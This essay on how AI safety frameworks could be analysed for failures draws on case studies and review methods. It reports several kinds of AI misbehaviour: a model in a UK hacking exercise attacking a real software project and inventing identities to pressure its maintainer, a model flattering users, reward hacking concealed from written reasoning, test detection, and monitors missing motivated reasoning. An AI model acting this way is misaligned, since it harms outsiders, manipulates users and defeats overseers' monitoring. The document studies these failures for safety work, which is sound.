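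Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "expected". MCP's trust model assumes the settings are trustworthy, so each application's developers have to protect them. OX says it had been raising the issue since November 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026).

Anthropic's position is reasonable for a program on a laptop, since a person who can edit its settings can usually do worse things already. It is less reasonable for a website that lets customers add their own tools by filling in a form. If the site copies the form into the settings, a stranger on the internet can write the command. The trust model makes the website responsible for preventing this, so its programmers need to know that they have this responsibility.

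Anthropic later clarified the assumption in an update to MCP's security policy, when people were already running tens of thousands of servers. Rescorla and Korver's guidelines would have let Anthropic rule the attack out of scope only if it did so in writing and gave a reason. If the company had needed to do that in November 2024, critics could have disputed the assumption before there were any servers that a change could break. One fix proposed in 2026 would make applications start only verified servers, each with a published description in a set format. No existing local server could then have started until its author published a description.

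Having the argument earlier might not have changed how it ended, because Anthropic still thinks it is right. MCP's critics also have no body like the IESG to appeal to. Two lead maintainers, appointed for life, hold ultimate authority over the protocol, and six core maintainers make the final technical decisions.

Review before release can't catch everything. An unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark built up trust over 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. A reviewer of an early version would presumably have found nothing wrong. A misuse analysis of MCP itself could have listed tools that turn malicious after people come to rely on them, but someone would still have had to act on it. When the maintainers launched an official registry of servers, they left source code scanning for a later version.

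Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions exist for MCP to be less secure than it should be, and that somebody should measure whether it is. They don't claim to have shown that this has already happened.

### OpenAI's flattering update

MCP began without a formal outside review, but companies with safety frameworks have had failures too. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got past the company's checks.

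The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested how its models answered questions on subjects such as suicide. It checked its most advanced models for severe risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A flattering chatbot can do harm even if nobody intends it, but none of the tests before launch tracked flattery. Staff had been discussing the danger for a while, OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged flattery, and its researchers were studying related problems, but none of this had become part of the release process.

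OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and they liked it. But its measures in such trials included thumbs-up clicks, which it had also used to help train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would likely do well on this measure. A failure analysis can find this kind of fault on paper if its author asks how a bad model might pass the trial.

Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over their impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a rough measurement or a tester's judgement.

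OpenAI knew about the risk of flattery but had left it off the list of risks that could stop a release. An outside reviewer might well have asked why every risk on that list required a malicious actor. Still, an analysis written a year earlier could have dismissed flattery as a nuisance because, according to OpenAI, far fewer people then used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

The company also corrected the mistake quickly. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full return to the old version, which took about 24 hours. A company that can undo an error in five days can reasonably leave some errors to be discovered after release, though this does little for anyone who made an impulsive decision before the fix.

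### A British test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what advanced models can do, including how attackers could use them. In July 2026, it gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and deliberately given the models internet access.

AISI's *Incident Report* states that in ten of the runs, a model took action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious one, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges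 that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

AISI lists several causes:

- It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise. Its general security system eventually flagged unusual traffic, and staff then shut everything down within about an hour.
- A mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible by the permitted route in a number of runs. But models also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed.
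- Nobody had told the models to leave real people alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary.
- AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so its staff knew about them and had the tools to apply them. The judgement about internet access needed an expiry date or a condition for cancelling it, such as the arrival of a much more capable model. Tom Jones makes a similar complaint about web standards. The case suggests that requiring an analysis to be repeated can matter more than specifying when the first one must be written.

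Anthropic had considered the general danger. Its April risk assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, included a threat model for misaligned behaviour (Anthropic, 2026). IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's admission that reckless and deceptive behaviours "do not appear to be completely absent" from that model. There was also a public precedent, which Anthropic has called a warning sign. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting library, rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

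A month after the test, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this and some similar incidents to poor operational security and two weaknesses in its models. One was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The other was motivated reasoning, in which a model justifies whatever conclusion lets it continue. Anthropic had described both weaknesses in earlier publications.

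The danger arose at a stage where safeguards were weak. According to IST, Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before letting agents use a new model more widely inside the company. But AISI was running Mythos 5 on its own systems with the filters off, and any containment there was up to AISI.

Rules that encourage outside testing, such as the EU's Code of Practice, could make such situations more common. Giving evaluators a model with few safeguards is sensible, because filters can hide its capabilities, but it also puts the least restrained version on somebody else's computers. A failure analysis of any such rule should state who must contain the model on those computers and how.

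### What the replays found

AISI then investigated the model itself. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run in a simulation with no internet connection. To the model's notes on its earlier work, they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. They then added a section to the notes with an instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

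Mythos 5 would have scored well if a company had measured this risk by asking the model what it thought of such an attack. Six of the seven models in this part of the study showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though for some the gap depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

Anthropic examined one of its own incidents involving Mythos 5 and concluded that the monitor it uses to review transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged the incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look permitted. A safety case that relies on such a monitor should list this kind of reasoning as a condition under which the monitor fails.

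Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new scenarios, all simulated, to see whether other models would attack an outsider during a hacking exercise.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

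The newer Claude models had low figures, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

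The incident at least gave evaluators something to test for. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on the scenarios before its public release, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A few months earlier, AISI hadn't expected behaviour this severe.

### Google's misplaced penalty

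Developers train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, but a model can sometimes get the reward without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model asked for a program that sorts lists might write one that only prints the answers to the tests. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor may be able to detect a planned shortcut there. But if developers penalise reasoning that mentions shortcuts, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and still take them.

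*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's longer safety report. During training, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

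Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number then rose by the same 26%, to 126. A monitor relying on the written reasoning would have missed about 11 of them at the start and about 46 at the end. Because it would have detected 89 shortcuts at the start and 80 at the end, the model would have seemed to be improving.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacks appeared there about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the difference, although the evidence comes from only two runs. The run with the penalty was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model, so the accident didn't harm users.

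Google had considered this kind of risk. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes threat models for misuse and loss of control, as well as sections on the key assumptions behind its assessment and on cheating by the model. Dragan and Popa use the accident to explain why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Because the penalty was introduced by mistake, a longer list of threats is unlikely to have prevented it. An automatic check that the reward system can't read the reasoning might have, and someone doing a failure analysis could have proposed one by asking how anyone would notice a misplaced penalty.

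Sometimes a model is released before there is a way to detect what it can do. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Outsiders didn't know this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

### Sorting the causes

| Failure | Main cause | What an analysis before adoption could have done |
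|---|---|---|
| MCP client registration | A safeguard that few implementers could apply | Helped, if a reviewer had asked who would apply it |
| MCP settings file | An assumption that the designers didn't make clear enough | Brought the argument forward to 2024, perhaps with the same result |
| GPT-4o update | A risk outside the list that could stop a launch | Put flattery on the list, or shown that the user trial rewarded it |
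| AISI's test | A stage that the company's review didn't cover, and an old judgement | Settled who contains the model, and when to think again |
| Mythos 5's behaviour | A known risk that direct questions measure poorly | Little, unless someone had compared the model's answers with its actions |
| Google's training run | A plain mistake | Little, apart from suggesting an automatic check |

Others could reasonably classify these failures differently. OpenAI's was also a failure of measurement, for instance, and AISI's faulty instructions were a plain mistake. But the danger was foreseeable in every case. OpenAI's staff had discussed flattery, Anthropic had published a threat model, and AISI had considered the risk of internet access and accepted it. Requiring these organisations only to list more threats would not have addressed most of what went wrong, which concerned who had to act, at what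 stage, and on what evidence.

As with the protocol flaws, a few chosen incidents can't show how often safety frameworks fail. These are well known because the organisations involved published detailed accounts. Failures that a company never noticed, or kept quiet, wouldn't appear here.

Working out a rate is difficult even for a company that searches its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In August Anthropic found a fourth case among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million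 transcripts of many kinds, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as severe.

That is about one case in 47,000 or one in 120 million, depending on which transcripts one counts. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs. The three figures don't contradict one another, because the tests and models were different. But a company that can choose its denominator after an incident could make the same record look alarming or negligible.

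## How a requirement for AI frameworks could work, and the objections to it

Researchers have proposed several ways for AI companies to look for dangers more thoroughly. Most come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They mainly deal with analyzing models, but parts of them would also work on a framework.

### SaferAI's search for unlisted risks

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is the SaferAI proposal behind the criteria that Stelling and colleagues used to grade companies. It has a company start with the risks that researchers have already described. The company may leave out a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the company's model, and must document the reason. Anthropic's explanation for having no threshold on cyberattacks, that it prioritises other risks, would not meet this requirement.

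The company then looks for risks that nobody has described, through open-ended red teaming, in which testers search for ways a model could do harm without being limited to a fixed list. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. A company might have judged the danger by testing what a model had learned in training, but that test would overlook the knowledge a user can now supply along with the question.

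The next step is risk modelling, which the EU Code also requires. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which start with a problem such as a burst pipe and follow what might happen next, and fault trees, which start with the disaster and work back to the failures that could cause it. Campos and colleagues want AI companies to write similar scenarios and estimate the probability of each step.

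The company also sets a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept. US aviation rules, for example, allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues give a hypothetical example for AI. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the company must meet a certain security standard to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

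The risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the level of protection depend on one another, so choosing any two determines the third. If a company raises its threshold without improving its protections, it has agreed to more risk, and outsiders could hold it accountable for that. But Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't show rigorously that a given level of protection keeps the risk within the tolerance, so for now much of the arithmetic would rest on expert guesses.

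### Safety cases with an assigned critic

A safety case is an argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how one would work for an AI model. The company would write the argument, a reviewer would check it, and a board or regulator would decide whether the model can go ahead.

A safety framework applies to all of a company's models, while a safety case covers a particular model. But Buhl and colleagues point out that a safety case has to show both that the company followed its framework and that following it is enough, for instance by explaining why a model below the threshold is safe to release. This brings safety cases closer to framework-level analysis than most of the alternatives. The drawback is that a company would usually write a safety case when the framework was already in force.

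People arguing that something is safe tend to leave out awkward possibilities, and a reviewer may not notice the omissions. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, therefore propose putting AI systems "on trial". Outside experts would write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and evaluators would consider it alongside the safety case before deciding. The proposal is based partly on the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, in which outside experts debate and formally vote. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to fund the critics so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

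*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows what a critic can find. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It reasoned in part that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, so a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do so.

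The six reviewers looked for people who had caused severe harm without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks were enough to cause the harm.

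The second example is weaker than the first, because the reviewers had defined severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion. Still, one good counterexample is enough to put the premise in doubt. The reviewers also found that DeepMind had cited "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this premise, but its paper contained no formal threat modelling or worked examples.

### STPA and the caretaker

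Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in systems made up of people as well as machines. Aviation, rail and defence organisations use it. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried it on a sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside a company. The analysis has four stages:

1. List the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.
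2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what they hear back.
3. For each action a controller can take, ask whether harm could follow if it is missing, if it is the wrong action, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or not long enough.
4. Work out why each of these might happen.

In the block of flats with the shared door code, one such action is changing the code. The caretaker might fail to change it after a leak, change it because of a false report, change it a month late, or prop the door open during the change and forget to close it afterwards.

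Mylius identified a similar delay, in which a company's security team detects that an agent is trying to send out secret files but puts off shutting it down because managers want an important research task finished. The security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. STPA can find this kind of problem because its diagram includes managers as well as software, whereas STRIDE covers only attacks. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA into a guideline for AI developers.

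Mylius cites the best evidence that STPA is worth the effort, a Google pilot on the reliability of the company's services. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects. If they had done the analysis earlier, it would probably have led them to prevent at least four major incidents. That judgement was made in hindsight, and one of the pilot's two authors also co-wrote the STPA handbook. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could find such problems, and asks companies to state in their frameworks which method they use.

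### The chance of missing a danger

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more basic complaint in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series of signed opinion pieces from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They reviewed five companies' frameworks from 2023 to 2025. None included a way to estimate the chance that the company would fail to anticipate or detect a dangerous ability. To show the problem, they inserted phrases such as "we believe" and "we assess" wherever the companies had stated a test result as fact.

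Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has passed a threshold. Its tests catch nine in ten models that have passed, and never flag one that hasn't. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model has passed anyway is

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%.

If the tests catch only six in ten, the chance is 9%. The company sees the same clean result either way, so it can't tell how much risk it is taking unless it estimates how often its tests miss.

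Companies have since revised several of these frameworks. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report discusses hidden abilities, and the EU Code requires a safety margin in case test results are too low. Neither amounts to the published estimates that Collman and colleagues want. They accept that critics would dispute any number a company gave, and see that dispute as the main reason to give one. They also believe AI research is very likely to end in an extinction-level disaster, but their point about missed dangers doesn't depend on this belief.

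### One clause, analysed

The following clause and its analysis are an illustration, and no company wrote them:

> Before releasing a model to the public, the company will test it. If the model has passed the capability threshold, the company will apply the stronger protections before release.

An RFC author would have to list the attacks and say which ones succeed. The analysis below does the same for the clause and adds failures.

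| Attack or failure considered | Does the clause stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A product team wants to release a model that tested above the threshold, without the stronger protections | Yes | The clause forbids it |
| A customer tries to misuse a model that tested above the threshold | Partly | The protections apply, but some attempts will get through |
| The tests understate what the model can do | No | The stronger protections never apply |
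| Staff use the model for months before release | No | The clause applies only at release |
| The company offers a "preview" to selected customers | No | The clause doesn't define "public" |
| Managers raise the threshold as a model approaches it | No | The clause doesn't fix which threshold applies |
| Users get more out of the model later, with better tools | No | The clause requires only one round of tests |

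The analysis leaves out theft by a foreign intelligence service, because a rule about release can't prevent it and the company has a separate security policy. It also leaves out harm from models that really are below the threshold, because the ordinary usage rules cover them. A reviewer could challenge the first exclusion by asking whether the security policy protects a model before release.

The clause assumes that the threshold is in the right place, that testers can draw out the model's abilities at least as well as users can, and that the model doesn't hide them. Testers often try to bring out hidden abilities by training the model on examples of people doing the task. Clymer and colleagues explain that this can fail if there are too few examples, if the model would do the task differently from people, or if an advanced model resists the training.

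Some risk remains. With the invented numbers above, a model released as below the threshold has a 2.4% chance of being above it. Even when the stronger protections apply, some customers will get past them.

Better wording can close four of the five gaps:

> The company will test each model before anyone outside the test team uses it, and every three months afterwards. A model that has crossed the threshold needs the stronger protections before any further use, inside or outside the company. The threshold is the one in force when the model's training began, unless a later one is stricter.

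The new clause makes staff wait for the tests, and a company that finds it set a threshold far too low can't correct the mistake until the next model. An outside reviewer could be allowed to grant exceptions. The clause also doesn't solve the problem of tests that underestimate what a model can do, so the company needs a margin of safety. For example, it could test the model on easier versions of a dangerous task and apply the protections once the model can do those.

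Finding these gaps took only a close reading of two sentences, without any knowledge of weapons or of how models work. But no wording can guarantee that managers will obey the clause. Collman and colleagues note that Anthropic once promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and later dropped the promise. Without such financial planning, a company may find it too expensive to follow its own rule.

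### Who reviews, and what they can block

Buhl et al. and Clymer et al. describe the first four designs in this table, mostly for models. The fifth adapts the IETF's procedure to frameworks.

| Design | Who reviews | Can the reviewer block? | What the public sees | What triggers an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | A separate team in the company | Only if the company has promised to wait | Whatever the company publishes | Set dates and new evidence |
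| Report to a regulator | The regulator, for information | No | Possibly nothing | Set dates and new evidence |
| Licence | The regulator | Yes | Perhaps the reasons for the decision | Changes outside the approved conditions |
| Trial | Evaluators, after hearing outside critics | Yes, and they can withdraw approval | Discussions, apart from trade secrets | Continuous monitoring |
| Limited hold | A panel of outside specialists | Yes, on listed grounds | The analysis, the objections and the replies | Any change that weakens the framework |

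Some countries already use the licence design for nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways. If a regulator refuses a plant's licence, the plant stays closed, but if it refuses an AI company's new framework, the company carries on with its old one. That is useful if the new version is weaker. If the company has no framework yet, refusing a poor one means it can release models without any framework, unless the law forbids releases until one is approved.

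What triggers a review matters as much as who does it. Buhl and colleagues suggest updating a safety case at regular intervals and whenever something undermines it, such as a new way around a model's safeguards. A company can also write a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvements, then write a new one once the model exceeds them.

### Paperwork without thought

On 2 September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, a documented argument that it was safe.

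*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how this had happened. BAE Systems drew up the safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

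Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session when about 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, were still open or poorly dealt with.

This is strong evidence that a compulsory analysis can be worse than none, since this one reassured people who should have been worried. But Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". He wanted them to be short "risk cases" that start from what could go wrong, with a major role for the people who use the equipment. The government's response included a new military aviation authority, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009).

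The 40% figure also suggests a simpler rule, which is to ban sign-off while serious items are unresolved. If the fatal risk was among those left open, this rule might have helped where a longer list wouldn't have. Haddon-Cave also complains that auditors checked the process and not the substance, a weakness that Anthropic's planned yearly check could share.

### Publication that helps attackers

Attackers could use a frank analysis to find the weakest safeguards, though some entries would be more dangerous to publish than others. A terrorist gains nothing from learning that managers could raise a threshold, but might gain from a description of the requests a filter fails to catch. A company could therefore publish most of a framework-level analysis and show the rest only to reviewers.

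METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on sabotage by its own models show how an outside reviewer can assess redactions. METR (2026) considered the scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether the missing material was important. In an earlier review, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. After its pilot study of four companies, METR stated that it had not relied on any important redacted information, except where noted.

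The arrangement works less well when the important part is secret, as in METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. But readers still learn that something is missing, which they might not if the company published an edited analysis on its own.

### Delay

Campos and colleagues reply that a company can do much of this work earlier. It can model risks, set its tolerance and choose its thresholds before the final training run, leaving only the tests and the open-ended search until afterward. People also find it easier to be strict when no release date is near. A framework-level analysis doesn't need a finished model.

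The delay could still be long. The review of DeepMind's safety case took three months, and Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months. If every revision had to wait for a review of that length, the company would spend most of its time under rules it already knew were faulty. It would be better to let corrections and stricter rules take effect immediately, and require a review first only for changes that weaken the rules. Companies and reviewers would sometimes disagree about whether a change did so, as they might over Meta's 2026 revision.

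Mylius argues that delaying adoption is worthwhile because software defects cost far more to fix later. This argument is weaker for frameworks, which are easy to amend, so the main reason to wait is the harm a faulty rule could allow before it is amended.

### Too few qualified reviewers

The TLS working group struggles to find people who can do formal analysis, and AI companies would compete to hire many of the people who could review their frameworks. Buhl and colleagues consider a capable review body essential and expect that governments may have to pay unusually high salaries to staff one.

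The workload is manageable for frameworks, however. The DeepMind review took about four person-months. At that rate, four people could review twelve companies' frameworks in a year. This is only a rough estimate, because a framework might need more or less work than a safety case. The team also began by reading about safety cases, which suggests that capable people can learn at least part of the job.

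Reviewing every model would take far more people. Buhl and colleagues suggest that new review bodies start by giving advice and gain the power to decide once they have had some practice.

### Threats too poorly understood to list

Collman and colleagues argue that even a careful list of dangers will be incomplete, because advanced AI will produce some that nobody could have predicted. Britain's AI Security Institute saw more severe behaviour in its July 2026 test than it had expected. Campos and colleagues accept that the field does not understand in detail how AI could cause harm in the real world.

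This is a better argument against relying on a list than against writing one. Collman and colleagues themselves want companies to assume they have missed something and to leave room for it. They cite the oil industry, which investigates accidents and near misses to try to find and document unknown risks.

Many failures of a framework are also easier to foresee than failures of a model. For example, a reviewer can notice that a rule doesn't cover internal use without predicting what a future model will do. IAPS's *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks* recommends a similar order of work, in which companies first check that they cover the essential activities, while building databases of attackers' methods for later use.

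### False assurance

An analysis can persuade people that a system is safer than it is. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated how doubts add up in a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment had seven parts, all of which had to be true. A reader who is 95% confident in each part can be only 70% confident in the conclusion. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the reader would need to be 99.3% confident in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95.

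The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that the argument fails if any part fails. Barrett and colleagues point out that separate arguments for the same claim could raise confidence in it. But a complete safety case would have many more than seven parts.

Buhl and colleagues report little empirical research on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The best reply to this objection is that companies already express confidence in their safeguards, and an analysis at least shows what that confidence depends on. This reply holds only if readers see the doubts in the analysis. A company could help by stating the residual risk on the first page, and by having outsiders search for flaws, as Barrett and colleagues recommend.

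### Reviewers who depend on the company

Having an independent adviser didn't help in the Nimrod case. A reviewer who needs a company's money, data or goodwill has reasons to be lenient. The company may also decide whether a review happens. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't by the time the report came out. METR later reviewed one section.

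Reviewers who are distant from the company can lack information they need. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had little contact with the company and worked mainly from public documents. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to release the model, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. METR, by contrast, saw Anthropic's unredacted 2025 report and got further evidence on request, and Anthropic revised the report during the review.

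With public funding, as Clymer and colleagues propose, critics would no longer depend on companies for money, but they would still depend on them for information. They would also need a legal right to see the evidence, so that a company couldn't respond to a harsh review by shutting them out of the next one.
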